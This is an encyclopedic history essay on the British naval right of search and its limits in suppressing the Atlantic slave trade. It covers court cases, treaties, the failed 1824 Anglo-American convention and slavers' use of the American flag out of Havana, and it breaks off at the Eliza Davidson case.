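# The naval right of search and slave ships under the American flag

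## Why a warship could not stop a foreign slave ship in peacetime

The right of search is a warship's power to stop a foreign merchant ship, board it and examine its cargo and papers. Britain banned its own subjects from the slave trade in 1807. From 1817 to 1862 it tried to end the rest of the Atlantic trade by persuading other governments, one at a time, to let British warships search their merchant ships. Most of the maritime states of Europe eventually consented. The United States, which had outlawed the trade, refused until 1862, and France consented in 1831 but later withdrew its consent. Slave traders responded by sailing under the flags of countries whose ships British officers could not search.

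The slave trade remained very large. According to a note to *Of Offences Against the Law of Nations*, a lecture by the American jurist James Kent, slave ships brought 45,000 enslaved Africans into Rio de Janeiro in 1828 alone. Britain had the strongest navy in the world, but the law restricted which ships its captains could board.

### The flag state and its exceptions

On the high seas, a merchant ship was subject only to its flag state, the state whose nationality it held. Lawyers of the period treated the ship as part of that state's territory, so a foreign officer who boarded uninvited committed a trespass unless the law of nations (as international law was then called) specifically excused him. The rule held even for serious crimes. Kent cites *United States v. Palmer*, in which the Supreme Court held that American courts could not try a foreigner under the piracy statute of 1790 for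 a robbery aboard a ship that belonged wholly to foreigners. Punishing the robber was left to the nation whose flag the ship flew.

War was the main justification for stopping a foreign ship. A state at war could stop neutral merchant ships because they might be carrying enemy property, taking contraband to an enemy port, or trying to run a blockade. The warship sent an officer across by boat to read the ship's papers and, if they looked wrong, search the cargo. British officers had long practice at this because Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815.

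British officers also used the right of search for impressment, the forcible taking of sailors into the British navy. Before 1815 they boarded American merchant ships and carried off men they claimed were British subjects. These claims were often wrong, so no sailor aboard was safe, wherever he was born.

British warships also found slave ships when they boarded vessels in wartime, and for a few years British judges condemned some of them. In the case of the *Amedie*, an American ship carrying captives to a Spanish colony, Sir William Grant reasoned that Britain, having abolished the trade, could now presume it unlawful. An owner who wanted his captives back had to prove that the law of his own country let him own them. American law did not, so the *Amedie*'s owner lost. Sir William Scott, the judge of the High Court of Admiralty in London, applied the same test to a Swedish slave ship, the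 *Diana*, and gave the ship back because Sweden had not yet banned the trade.

Grant's test nearly let British courts enforce other countries' bans on the slave trade. But all these captures happened during the war, so nobody had to ask what entitled a British officer to board a foreign ship. After the peace of 1815 there were no enemies or neutrals, so the belligerent right of search no longer applied.

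### Le Louis

The question came before Scott in December 1817. According to the High Court of Admiralty's law report of the case, *Le Louis*, the French ship of that name left Martinique for the coast of Africa on 30 January 1816. On 11 March a British cutter, the *Queen Charlotte*, caught it ten or twelve leagues south of Cape Mesurado, near present-day Monrovia. The French crew fought, killing eight of the cutter's men and wounding twelve, and three of the French died. The ship carried no captives, though the Crown alleged that twelve had been bargained for. A British court in Sierra Leone condemned the ship, and the owners appealed.

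The Crown's lawyers argued that France had promised by treaty in November 1815 to abolish the trade, and that a court should presume it had kept its word unless the owners showed otherwise. They also said that the owners had come to court "with hands stained with blood", and that a British officer had special reason to look into the ship's nationality because it had British colours in a locker and had until recently belonged to British subjects. (British ministers made a much broader argument of this kind from 1841, when they claimed a "right of visit" to check a ship's title to its flag.) Stephen Lushington, for the owners, answered that the captors were the ones stained with blood. *The 'melancholy transaction'. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817* (Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies) quotes him calling the seizure "mere lawless violence".

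Scott ruled for the slave traders, though he said from the bench that he disliked their business. He first held that no nation could search another's ships on the open sea in peacetime. If Britain had such a right, every nation had it, and the result, in Kent's summary, would be "gigantic mischief and universal war". Other governments had already rejected a British proposal for mutual search off Africa, which was some evidence that the right did not exist without their agreement.

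That left piracy, the one crime for which any state could seize any ship in peacetime. Pirates robbed at sea without any government's authority and threatened everyone's shipping, so the law treated them as enemies of all. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, had argued that slave traders should be treated the same way. Scott thought the facts did not support the comparison. Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies quotes him as saying that slave traders confined their dealings to particular countries, "without exciting the slightest apprehension in others". The remark may seem chilling because it disregards the people of those particular countries, but it accurately described how the law then defined piracy.

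The slave trade was not a crime of any other kind under the law of nations either. Only the settled practice of all civilised states or a general convention could have made it one, but Britain itself had carried on the trade until a few years before, and Spain and Portugal still did. Kent notes that France's first published decree against the trade dates from January 1817, ten months after the cutter took *Le Louis*, and was only partial.

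An obvious objection was that a court which handed back a slave ship protected a crime, and that the next French ship might arrive full of captives bound for a French port. Scott answered that the court must undo the unlawful seizure and "leave the foreigner to the justice of his own country". If French law allowed the voyage, even the Crown accepted that a British court could not condemn the ship. If French law forbade it, the penalty was for a French court to impose.

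This reasoning is hard to fault as law, but it assumes that the flag state would act against its own slave ships. A government could pass a ban to please the British and then send no warships and prosecute nobody. A British officer who knew this still had no right to board. Scott accepted this consequence. He held that ending the slave trade was a good cause, but that no nation could pursue it "by trampling on the independence of other states".

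Congress in 1820 and Parliament in 1824 declared slave trading to be piracy, but neither statute gave warships the right to search foreign ships in peacetime. Each applied only to the citizens and ships of the state that passed it. Kent wrote of the American act that "declaring the crime piracy does not make it so" under the law of nations.

### The Antelope

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *The Antelope* in 1825, three years after Joseph Story, sitting in the federal circuit court in Massachusetts, had held that the slave trade violated the law of nations. An American cruiser had brought in a ship with Africans aboard, and the consuls of Spain and Portugal claimed them as the property of their countrymen. Chief Justice John Marshall conceded that the trade was contrary to the law of nature, since everyone has a natural right to the fruits of his own labour. But he said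 that the Court must not yield to feelings and "must obey the mandate of the law", and that the test of the law of nations was what nations had in fact done. The trade did not violate that law, because Europe and America had traded in slaves without censure for nearly two centuries.

Marshall argued that all nations held the right to trade in slaves by common consent, and that each could lose it only by its own consent. Nations were equal, he reasoned. "Russia and Geneva have equal rights", and so "no one can rightfully impose a rule on another". A state could give up the trade for its own people, but this did not bind any other state. He added that even where a ship's own country had banned the trade, a foreign cruiser could not bring the ship in for trial in peacetime, because "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another".

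Under Marshall's premise, every state, however small, had a veto over how other states treated its ships. If a hundred governments banned the slave trade and allowed searches but one did not, the whole trade could in principle continue under that one country's flag.

### The network of treaties

Scott's ruling still allowed a state to gain by agreement the right of search it could not take by force, and the British government began seeking such agreements. According to Kent's notes, at the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in November 1818 it was still asking the great powers both for mutual search and for a declaration that the trade was piracy. France, Austria, Prussia and Russia refused both, and a second attempt at Verona in 1822 also failed. The change in British policy was therefore less complete than it is according to Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies, in which the ruling made British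 diplomats drop the talk of piracy and turn to treaties with single states. Britain did succeed when it bargained with states individually, and by 1818 Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands had all conceded mutual search.

"Mutual" meant that each side's warships could search the other's merchant ships. The British navy was so much larger than its partners' that the exchange was unequal in practice, but the equal terms mattered because a government that signed gave up no more on paper than Britain did. In the *Treaty between His Britannic Majesty and His Majesty the King of the Netherlands*, signed at The Hague on 4 May 1818, the two kings aimed not only to stop their own subjects from trading in slaves but also to keep slave traders from other countries from using the British and Dutch flags "as a Protection to this nefarious Traffic". The drafters already expected traders to choose whichever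 flag would protect them, and traders did so as the treaties spread.

Under these early treaties, a captured ship went before a mixed commission, a court with judges from both treaty states, which decided whether it was a slaver. The Dutch treaty set up two, one at Freetown in Sierra Leone and the other at Paramaribo in Suriname. If the two judges disagreed, they drew lots to decide which side's arbitrator would break the tie. The court could condemn the ship and free the captives but could not punish the crew, whose own government was supposed to try them. Because neither country's courts alone judged the other's ships, this arrangement partly met the point about equality that Marshall would make in 1825.

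France insisted on stricter limits. The *Convention between His Majesty and the King of the French*, signed in Paris on 30 November 1831, allowed mutual search only along the West African coast from Cape Verde to ten degrees south of the equator, and within twenty leagues of Madagascar, Cuba, Puerto Rico and the coast of Brazil. Only warships with special authority from both governments could search. France also refused a mixed commission, and French ships went to French courts.

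The legal equality of states also protected some flags better than others. By 1839 British ministers had concluded that Portugal was systematically breaking its treaty promises, and Parliament authorised the navy to search suspected Portuguese slavers by force. Portugal could not fight Britain over this, and in 1842 it signed a much stricter treaty.

### The equipment clause

Under the first treaties, a warship could detain a slaver only if it found captives on board. This was a serious gap, because a slaver spent most of its voyage without any. It crossed from the Americas empty, waited on the African coast while agents gathered people ashore, and could load several hundred of them in a few hours when no warship was in sight. Until then, a naval officer could board a ship fully fitted out for the trade and have to let it go. *Le Louis* was fitted out in this way and had no captives on board.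 The Crown based its case about the ship's purpose on the quantity of water, the stock of beans, the irons missing from the cargo list and the platforms built into the hull.

An equipment clause made such fittings enough. The British-Portuguese treaty of 1842, as printed in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, let officers detain a ship and send it to a mixed commission if they found any one of a list of things aboard, or could prove that it had been aboard during the voyage. The list begins with hatches that had open gratings, where an ordinary merchant ship had closed ones (people below needed air, and most cargo did not). Next come more partitions in the hold or on deck than lawful trade required. The Gazette's text continues with these:

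- spare planks ready for laying as a second deck, or slave deck;
- shackles, bolts or handcuffs;
- more water than the crew of a merchant ship would drink;
- an extraordinary number of water casks or other vessels for liquid;
- more mess tubs than the crew needed to eat from.

Most of these items were innocent by themselves. The drafters addressed this problem most directly for casks, because merchants on the same coast needed them to carry the palm oil they bought. A master with too many casks could save his ship by producing a certificate from the customs house at his port of departure, stating that the owners had given security that the casks were for palm oil or some other lawful cargo. The master therefore had to explain the casks, and the officer who found them no longer had to prove what they were for.

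The equipment clause also let the navy act earlier. Under a rule that required captives aboard, a warship had to let outward-bound slavers pass and could intervene only after traders had forced people into the hold. With the clause, it could seize a slaver before it took captives aboard. This is why British negotiators pressed so hard for the clause, and why traders looked for another flag after Spain accepted one in 1835.

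### Three ways to shelter under a flag

For a trader whose own flag now exposed him to search, there were several ways to get the use of another.

The crudest way for a slaver to use the American flag was to fly it without any right to it, often with forged papers. This false flag gave the ship no legal protection. A Spanish slaver under American colours was still Spanish, and a British warship with a treaty right over Spanish ships could take it. But from a distance a false flag looked the same as a true one, and an officer who boarded to check would have trespassed on an American ship if his suspicion was wrong.

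Sham ownership was harder to expose, because real officials had issued the papers. A slave trader sold his ship, on paper, to a citizen of a convenient country, who lent his name and took no part in the business. Liverpool merchants did this soon after 1807, selling ships to nominal owners in countries where the trade was still legal. A British warship seized one of these ships, the *Donna Marianna*, in 1810. A court at Freetown condemned it, and the appeal judges upheld the principle that a foreign flag gave no protection if the captors could prove British ownership. American traders used French papers in the same way. *United States v. La Jeune Eugenie*, which Story decided in 1822, concerned an American-built ship that had been American-owned until recently and had a French flag and register. He ruled that a foreign claimant whose title came from American owners must prove that no American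 interest remained. Both courts could question the ownership stated in the papers, but they needed evidence about the sale, which was more likely to be in a merchant's office than aboard the ship.

Last, the ship's nationality might be valid. The owner was as described in the papers, or the flag state's law did not require him to be, and the registration was sound. Today this would be called a flag of convenience, a nationality chosen for its legal protection and not for any real tie between ship and state. A British officer could board the ship, find every document true, see the shackles and the water casks, and still have no power to detain the ship unless the flag state had granted it by treaty.

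## The failed British-American agreement of 1824

Britain came closest to a search treaty with the United States in March 1824, when negotiators in London signed a convention that would have let each navy search the other country's merchant ships for slaves. The Senate then cut parts of the text, and the British government refused to accept one of the cuts. In 1834 Britain offered to accept that cut, but the American government still declined.

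### Adams's objections

In the Treaty of Ghent, which ended their war in 1814, Britain and the United States had promised to use their best endeavours to abolish the slave trade. They began discussing how to do this in London in 1818, when Lord Castlereagh invited the United States to join Britain in an arrangement like its new treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. According to *Suppression of the Slave Trade* (Boyles, 1971), Castlereagh tried to explain to the Americans that the mutual and controlled search he wanted differed from the wartime searches they remembered.

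John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, set out his objections in a letter of 2 November 1818. An extract appears in United States Reports' *Documents relating to the Slave-trade*, an appendix to the report of *The Antelope*. Most of it concerns the mixed commissions. Adams thought the right of search was reciprocal only because each partner had one of the two mixed courts on its own territory. Otherwise, letting a foreign navy search one's ships would be "rather a mark of vassalage than of independence". But the United States had no colonies in Africa or the West Indies where it could put a court. He also doubted that the Constitution allowed such a court. Federal judges held office during good behaviour, and Congress could impeach them. Half the judges of a mixed commission would be foreigners whom Congress could not remove, ruling on American statutes without appeal.

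The treaties also required the government of the country where a court sat to take in the captives the court freed and guarantee their liberty. Adams answered that the federal government could not do this because each state made its own law on the condition of black people. It could neither protect freed captives in the slave states nor control them in the free ones. Finally, he wrote that Americans hated searches by foreign officers even in wartime, and that the Senate would never agree to extend them to peacetime.

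The objections to the courts were about their design, which could have been changed. In October 1820 Stratford Canning, the new British minister in Washington, offered to put one of the courts in the United States. Brady's *Chained to History* recounts that Adams then fell back on broader objections. He said the United States stayed out of Europe's political arrangements, had already fought one war over the search of its ships, and was determined "in no case to yield the right of search in time of peace". Canning pointed out that the search would be mutual and that Portugal and the Netherlands had accepted it. Adams replied that those two countries probably felt dependent on Britain or obliged to it, and that "all concessions of principle tended to encourage encroachment".

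Some senators shared his dislike of foreign commitments. In January 1818 George Troup of Georgia had objected to acting with other nations against the trade because he thought any formal coalition would lead to foreign wars. James Burrill of Rhode Island replied that the trade would continue if one or two nations allowed it, however many others banned it. British ministers would make the same argument for the next forty years.

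In December 1820 Adams proposed instead that American and British warships off Africa sail together when convenient and share information, an early form of the joint cruising of 1842. Canning told him this was quite inadequate, but the British government accepted it because it could get nothing better. A British captain who met an American slaver still had to find an American warship, and there were very few. In April 1822 a House committee on the slave trade calculated that the US Navy's recent visits to the coast amounted to about ten months' service by a single ship over two years. The navy had sent no ship there since the middle of November.

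### Piracy as a way round the problem

The committee had broken with Adams in 1821 by recommending a limited right of search. It used Scott's judgment in *Le Louis* to answer the fear of setting a precedent. Scott had made the right depend on consent, so a treaty granting it could hardly imply that Britain already had it. To avoid the mixed commissions, the committee suggested that captors hand each ship over to the navy of its own country. It also predicted that as soon as one nation stopped watching its own ships, slave traders would use fraudulent papers to sail under its flag. The committee repeated its recommendation in a second report in 1822, but the House acted on neither report.

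A statute that Congress passed on 15 May 1820 offered another approach. It applied to American citizens in the crew of any slave ship, and to anyone in the crew of a ship that Americans owned or that sailed on their behalf. If a crew member covered by the law seized or decoyed an African on a foreign shore, or took one aboard, intending to enslave him, the courts were to treat the crew member as a pirate and sentence him to death. The committee that proposed this hoped that other countries would copy it until slave trading became piracy everywhere.

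In February 1823 Charles Fenton Mercer, a congressman from Virginia, moved that the president negotiate with the maritime powers to have the slave trade treated as piracy. The House agreed by 131 votes to 9. The vote gave Adams a way to accept mutual search without contradicting what he had told Canning. If slave traders were pirates, the United States could let British officers search for them in peacetime and still deny that they had any right to board law-abiding American merchant ships.

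In 1823 Adams instructed the American minister in Colombia to propose the same plan there, in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Mission to the Congress at Panama*. Adams wrote that if every maritime state adopted the American law making the slave trade piracy, that would probably be enough to end the trade, but that one country's warships would still need a treaty to capture another's slavers. Under such a treaty, the captor would have to deliver his prisoners to the courts of their own country and answer for any abuse.

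The right to board would therefore still come from consent, just as it did in the British treaty with the Netherlands. Calling the crime piracy mainly made the agreement easier for an American government to defend at home. Trial in the courts of the prisoners' own country was the more practical gain, because it answered nearly all of Adams's objections to mixed commissions.

### The convention and the Senate's cuts

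Rush began negotiating on these lines in January 1824, from a draft by Adams, and signed the convention on 13 March. According to an 1843 House of Lords speech recorded in Hansard, William Huskisson and Stratford Canning acted for Britain. The convention allowed warships of either country to detain, examine and capture slavers under either flag and deliver them for trial. The search zone covered the coasts of Africa, the West Indies and America. Another clause applied to British and American citizens who sailed aboard a third country's slavers. Both governments also promised to invite other states to join.

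The American government had insisted that Parliament first make slave trading piracy, and ministers acted quickly to do so. Hansard for 30 March 1824 records that Earl Bathurst asked the Lords to skip the committee stage, because if news of the bill's passage did not reach Washington before Congress rose, the convention would have to wait until November. The Lords passed the bill at that sitting.

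President James Monroe sent the convention to the Senate on 30 April and asked for a quick decision. Three weeks later he had to defend it in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Slave Trade Convention*, arguing that a captain who could not try his prisoners in his own country's courts had no motive to abuse the search. He also opposed confining the search to Africa, which he called "incompatible with the idea of such a crime", since if slave traders were pirates, they were pirates off Cuba or Carolina too. The senators approved the convention but still removed the coasts of America from the search zone and struck out the clause on citizens aboard third-country ships. They also argued over whether either side should be able to withdraw at short notice. Adams thought such a right absurd, since the United States could hardly urge other nations to make slave trading piracy while reserving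 the right to repeal its own law.

Adams's account of the reasons for the cuts is partly gossip, and as a candidate for president in 1824 he may have been quick to see malice in a vote against him. Mercer told him in May that the opposition was "merely personal", and Adams believed that supporters of a rival candidate, Treasury Secretary William Crawford, wanted to use the convention against him. He also noted that some southern senators "had taken a panic" at recent speeches in Parliament about abolishing slavery. The Lords did discuss the subject in their debate on the piracy bill. The peers talked mostly about slavery in the British West Indies, and Earl Grosvenor said he understood that the government's instructions to the colonies were meant to lead to its final abolition.

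### Britain's refusal

The House committee's report of February 1825, in United States Reports, shows that the British government refused to ratify the amended convention. Brady attributes the refusal to Parliament. The government accepted all but one of the Senate's changes and told its minister in Washington to offer a new treaty on those terms.

The main disagreement was over whether to exempt the American coasts from search. Boyles explains that Britain would not exempt them while the waters around its own West Indian islands stayed open to American search. Nearly twenty years later, according to Hansard's *The right of search*, a speaker in Parliament called this reason preposterous. He argued that the convention had already exempted the coasts of England, Scotland and Ireland because no slave trade existed there, and that the Senate had only asked for the same. But the House committee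 stated in 1825 that covert imports of captives continued from the Río de la Plata to the Amazon and through the islands, so the West Indies were the fairer comparison.

Monroe did not think the difference large enough to defeat the agreement, but he suspended the new treaty until Congress made its views known. The committee urged Congress to go ahead, since the United States had proposed the convention and "should be the last to reject" it, but nothing followed. Britain had refused the amended text but had also made the last offer.

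### The refusal of 1834

The subject received little attention until Britain and France concluded their own search conventions in 1831 and 1833. In August 1833 Sir Charles Vaughan, the British minister in Washington, invited the United States to join them, and his French colleague supported him. Louis McLane, Andrew Jackson's secretary of state, put them off. In Vaughan's report of their conversation, which Brady quotes, McLane said the government feared "aggravating the excited feelings of the Southern States", because attempts to found anti-slavery societies had made slaveholders everywhere suspicious of any federal action touching the slave trade. McLane conceded that joining the conventions "has nothing to do with Slavery, as it exists in the States". Vaughan warned him that giving in to the slaveholders would greatly harm the country's reputation in Europe.

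McLane left all of this out of his formal reply. He wrote that the objections earlier administrations had found insurmountable applied to the conventions, and that the president would in any case have declined because the right of search would extend to the American coast. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, treated the second objection as sincere and offered to exclude the coasts of the United States, which Britain had refused to do in 1824. He calculated that slavers would still have to cross thousands of miles of ocean among the warships of nearly every naval power, with no flag to protect them.

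By then John Forsyth of Georgia had succeeded McLane. On 4 October 1834 he replied that the president had definitively decided not to join any convention on the slave trade, and that he did not wish to discuss it. His new reason was that the United States had no territory outside its own continent, so a captured American ship would have to go home for trial, and the voyage would be ruined even if the court acquitted the owner. Adams had objected to foreign courts, and in 1824 the United States had itself insisted on trial in a ship's own country. The inconvenience Forsyth described was real, but it followed from that demand.

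### Testing the American reasons

Impressment came up constantly in the early talks, and American anger over it was genuine. In December 1821 Adams told Canning that his government could not consider peacetime search unless Britain bound itself never again to take a man from an American ship in wartime. Rush nevertheless signed the 1824 agreement without any such commitment, and most of the Senate's objections concerned other matters. The memory of impressment made it hard to win support for any search treaty, but it cannot by itself explain why this one failed.

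Equality between states and fear of the British navy are harder to separate. When asked whether he could think of anything worse than the slave trade, Adams said that letting foreign officers search American ships in peacetime would be "making slaves of ourselves". The convention dealt with equality about as well as a text could, since the powers were mutual and the draft was American, but it could not change the size of the British navy. In 1821 the House committee had played down this danger, arguing that Americans had little trade with Africa. They had far more along their own coast, which may be why the senators tolerated British searches off Africa but not at home.

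The evidence that the government was protecting slavery is weak for the first years. Adams disliked slavery, and the congressman who pushed hardest for an agreement came from Virginia, a slave state. Brady points out that planters there had more enslaved people than they needed and could sell them for more if no new captives arrived from Africa. For 1824, Adams's note about the southern senators is direct evidence of the motive, though the election was also a factor. For 1833, the evidence is McLane's own explanation. It was reported by a British diplomat who disapproved of it, but McLane had little reason to invent a motive that embarrassed his government. His explanation also fits the fact that the American answer did not change after Palmerston removed the objection about the coasts. Boyles likewise concludes that by 1834 domestic politics mattered more than hostility to Britain.

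## Slave ships leaving Havana under American colours, 1835–1841

Havana merchants ran most of the slave trade to Cuba, where planters were buying captives for a fast-growing sugar industry. Marques (2013), in *The United States and the Transatlantic Slave Trade to the Americas, 1776-1867*, estimates that slavers embarked about 110,000 people in Africa for Cuba between 1836 and 1840. Spain had promised in 1817 to give up the trade, but its officials in Cuba tolerated it, so the main danger to a slaver was the British navy. That danger grew in 1835, when Spain accepted an equipment clause that exposed its slavers to seizure on the way to Africa. The merchants changed their ships' papers and kept trading.

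### Portuguese papers

Portugal had not accepted such a clause, so many Spanish traders turned to its flag. In 1839 the Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone passed sentence on 37 ships under the British treaties with Spain; two had Spanish papers and thirty had Portuguese ones. Portuguese papers were easy to get. Of the 48 sets the judges saw in all their cases that year, 18 came from the Cape Verde Islands and ten from the small island of Príncipe. Portugal's consul-general in Baltimore issued another.

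A ship's papers often failed to settle its nationality, because the judges asked who owned it and where it traded. If it was owned in Havana and traded from there, they tried it as Spanish. They had a practical reason to prefer this, because the authorities broke up ships condemned as Spanish but sold those condemned as Portuguese intact. Marques notes that merchants in Sierra Leone sold condemned ships back to slave traders.

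A slaver with real Portuguese owners could still sail to Africa fully equipped for the trade. In August 1839 Parliament passed an act that let the navy seize Portuguese ships for their slaving equipment alone, although Portugal had not given the consent that Scott's ruling in *Le Louis* required. In April 1840 W. G. Ouseley, the British chargé d'affaires in Rio de Janeiro, warned Palmerston that Portuguese slave traders would probably now use the American flag.

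Some traders at Havana were already using the American flag. *Blind Justice* (Sparks, 2017) gives figures from British officials' lists of ships leaving Havana for Africa. The officials counted 71 ships in 1838, of which 41 were Portuguese and 20 American, and 59 in 1839, of which 26 were Portuguese and 23 American. The American share rose from 28 to 39 per cent, mostly because fewer Portuguese ships sailed.

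The 1839 act explains only a little of this, since it passed so late in the year. Slave traders had used American colours since at least 1836, when two Baltimore ships, the *Anaconda* and the *Viper*, left Havana under them fully equipped for slaving. Their cargo belonged to Pedro Forcade, a French slave trader. The British commissioners in Havana thought Forsyth's refusal of 1834 had encouraged Americans to enter the trade. Traders were thus using both the Portuguese and American flags within about a year of the Spanish treaty, and probably came to rely more on the American one as British judges learned to see through Portuguese papers.

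Many ships changed flags between leaving Havana and taking on captives, so the Havana lists, which give a ship's flag when it left Cuba, differ from Marques's figures, which concern the flag under which it carried captives. By Marques's figures, ships under the American flag took on only about 7 per cent of the captives bound for Cuba from 1836 to 1840, against 65 per cent for Portuguese ships and 27 per cent for Spanish ones.

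### How the change of flag worked

The ships were usually American-built. Marques estimates that American yards built the ships for 63 per cent of all slaving voyages in the 1830s, and Baltimore's fast schooners and brigantines were especially popular. Some traders ordered new ships. The Maryland Circuit Court's *Strohm v. United States* (1840) concerned the *Anne*, which a Baltimore merchant, John Strohm, had built for a Portuguese merchant living in Cuba. The customer sent two men from Havana to supervise the work and then take command of the *Anne* and a sister ship. Strohm declared under oath at the custom house that he owned the *Anne*. The customs collector registered the ship and immediately seized it.

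Most buyers could avoid this risk by waiting for a ship to reach Havana. In *Montell v. United States* (1840), heard in the Maryland Circuit Court, the government sued the owner of the schooner *Elvira* on a bond for the return of her crew. The ship had left Baltimore for Havana in May 1839 and never come back. Chief Justice Roger Taney, hearing cases in Maryland, ruled against the government, holding that an American owner could always sell his ship in a foreign port and discharge the crew there.

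An ordinary sale to a Spaniard made the ship Spanish, and a British warship could then seize it. A slave trader therefore needed to secure the ship in Havana but leave it American until it reached Africa. The New York Circuit Court's *United States v. The Catharine* (1840) describes how one group did this.

The *Catharine*, a Baltimore schooner, arrived in Havana in May 1839. Charles Tyng, an American broker there, first sold it for $7,750 to Pedro Martinez & Co., a leading slave-trading firm, but the firm backed out. He then chartered it to another American, John Thrasher, for a voyage to Príncipe. Ten days later he agreed to sell it to Simon de Teran, a partner in the Martinez firm, for $10,000. Teran was to pay $7,500 in advance and the rest after the ship reached Bona, on the African coast, and until then it belonged to Americans.

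The ship had two crews. Frederick Peterson, an American, was captain on paper, for $100 a month and a $300 bonus. He and seven others carried certificates of American citizenship, known as protections, but at least two of these men were British. The mate, a Scot, had signed on as Ebenezer Tucker of Salem, using a certificate that a shipping agent in Havana had given him. More than twenty Spaniards and Portuguese were also aboard, supposedly as passengers, but they appeared on a list among the ship's papers as officers and sailors, with Joseph Pereyra as master. Officially, Pereyra was only the agent in charge of the cargo.

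When the British warship *Dolphin* caught the *Catharine* in August, its officers found unsigned instructions hidden on Peterson. If a warship boarded, he was to take command with his American sailors, while "all the others are to be passengers". Under questioning he was to "always stick to the same story". Once the cargo was ashore, he was to cut the ship's register in two, post one half to a firm in Baltimore and bring the other back to Havana. The owners probably needed the register to clear themselves with the customs service, since the government recovered $1,200 on a separate bond for the return of the *Elvira*'s register.

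Pereyra and his men could then fit the slave deck, load captives and sail back under another flag. American papers were useful on the way out because the equipment clause did not apply to American ships. But an American who carried captives could hang under the piracy act of 1820, and the district judge in the *Catharine* case thought this was why the ship was to become Spanish before the return voyage. A British warship could then seize it, but the traders ran that risk only on the way back.

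In 1839 the judges at Sierra Leone condemned three ships that had kept their American papers until they took captives aboard. Two had come before the court earlier as American ships, the *Mary Ann Cassard* and the *Mary Cushing*, and the judges had refused to try them. Both ships came back carrying captives, under the names *Violante* and *Sete de Avril*.

The arrangement also required the trader to trust his American captain, who had legal control of the ship. The captains of the *Florida* and the *Perry Spencer* broke up their ships at Sierra Leone that year, sold the pieces and kept the money.

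### Nicholas Trist

Slavers under American colours also needed papers from the American consul. Nicholas Trist, a Virginian, held that post in Havana from 1833, and for more than a year he was also Portugal's consul. He therefore signed papers for ships under both flags that Spanish traders were using. According to *Chained to History*, Palmerston complained in April 1839 that Trist had held both posts, and in July he accused Trist of having "lent his seal and signature to attest untruths".

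Trist answered his critics at great length, arguing that nobody should interfere with the sale of American ships and that if Britain wanted to stop the slave trade, it should start with the British factories that made the shackles. He added that Britain would supply the ships too if its yards built fast ones. Marques thinks he had a point, because British merchants did supply many of the goods that slave traders took to Africa. But Palmerston had complained about false papers, and what British merchants exported had no bearing on whether the papers were true.

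Whether Trist broke the law is less clear. He certified a crew list for the *Eliza Davidson* that named seven American citizens and four men whose nationality it described as unproven. Nothing in the list is obviously false, and American law allowed most of the sales and charters behind such voyages. But he could hardly claim ignorance, because British commissioners had written to his consulate about particular slavers in 1836, and he had replied that his government did not want even to discuss a treaty.

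Richard Madden, one of those commissioners, later attacked Trist in an open letter published in Boston. President Martin Van Buren sent Alexander Everett to Cuba to investigate, and told Congress in December 1839 that the laws on selling American ships abroad were "extremely defective". Trist kept his post until 1841, when the opposing party came to power in Washington and removed him. Marques thinks the removal was political, so it is weak evidence that anyone had found Trist guilty.

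### The ships taken to New York

In 1839 the Sierra Leone judges turned away eleven ships with American papers, though they had no doubt that all were slavers. British officers therefore began taking some of their captures to the United States.

In June 1839 the British warship *Buzzard* arrived in New York with the *Eagle* and the *Clara*, both of which were among the American ships on the 1838 list from Havana. *Niles' National Register*, a Baltimore weekly excerpted in Rare Newspapers' *Captured slave ship*, reported that both had been built in America and had American officers. The federal authorities nevertheless decided that the ships were really Spanish and declined to proceed against them. The judges at Sierra Leone had already refused to try the *Eagle* because its papers were American.

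The navy also sent in the *Wyoming*, the *Butterfly* and the *Catharine*. American judges condemned the *Butterfly* and, after an appeal, the *Catharine*.

The *Butterfly* left Havana in July with planks for a slave deck and 24 large casks, most of them in pieces. The *Dolphin* captured it off the African coast before it had taken any captives aboard. Prosecutors charged its captain, Isaac Morris, under an act of 1800 that forbade Americans to serve on a ship "employed or made use of" in carrying slaves between foreign countries. His lawyers answered that the ship had carried no captives, and that nobody could tell a slaving voyage from a lawful one until the ship loaded them.

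Taney, writing for the whole Supreme Court, rejected this in *United States v. Morris* (1840). He reasoned that a ship sailing to Africa to fetch captives was already employed in the slave trade, just as a whaling ship was employed in whaling before it reached the whales. The ruling let American courts act against a slaver with no captives aboard, provided the prosecution showed that the captain knew the purpose of the voyage. The equipment clause gave the mixed commissions a similar power. According to Marques, Morris was sentenced to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine but escaped before he could be locked up.

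The *Catharine* was a harder case because of the sale to Teran. The district judge was sure that Thrasher had fitted out the ship for the slave trade, but he released it because he thought the act covered only a ship that would carry captives while still American, and the *Catharine* was to become Spanish first. Justice Smith Thompson reversed the decision on appeal. He held that if the change of owner was part of the plan, the ship was forfeit from the start of the voyage, since otherwise the law could be "evaded with the utmost facility in every case".

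Thompson added that a genuine sale with delivery in Africa remained lawful. But he held that when a voyage looked as suspicious as this one, the person claiming the ship had to clear up the suspicion with convincing proof. Tyng, who now claimed the *Catharine* as his own, had not done so, and the evidence against the ship was unusually good. The *Dolphin*'s men had found a boiler big enough to cook for 300 people and about 570 wooden spoons. More than a year after the capture, somebody unloading the cargo found two bags of manacles, one of which held 175. The most damaging item was the paper hidden on Peterson. British sailors had got it by holding down and searching a drunken American captain on an American ship. No treaty allowed them to do this, and an officer who respected the flag would never have seen the paper.

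It was easier for the courts to condemn a ship than to punish the people involved. Marques records that the courts acquitted the *Catharine*'s Baltimore owners, Robert Allen and John Henderson, and that Peterson forfeited his bail. Of the seven men taken to court in 1839 and 1840, only Morris and one other received prison sentences. In the *Anne*'s case, Taney ruled that the guilty purpose of the owner, his agent or the master was enough to condemn the ship, even if the other two knew nothing.

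Marques believes that these cases ended the direct connection between Baltimore shipbuilders and Cuban slave traders. The American flag almost disappeared from the Cuban trade in the 1840s, but the prosecutions were probably only part of the reason. Sugar prices also fell in those years, hurricanes ruined the island's coffee plantations, and a new Spanish governor tried to enforce the ban.

### The *Eliza Davidson*

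In April 1840 the British and Spanish Mixed Court of Justice at Sierra Leone condemned a ship with American colours and an American register. *Mixed Court report on seized 'Eliza Davidson'* shows how the judges got round the difficulty that had stopped them the year before.

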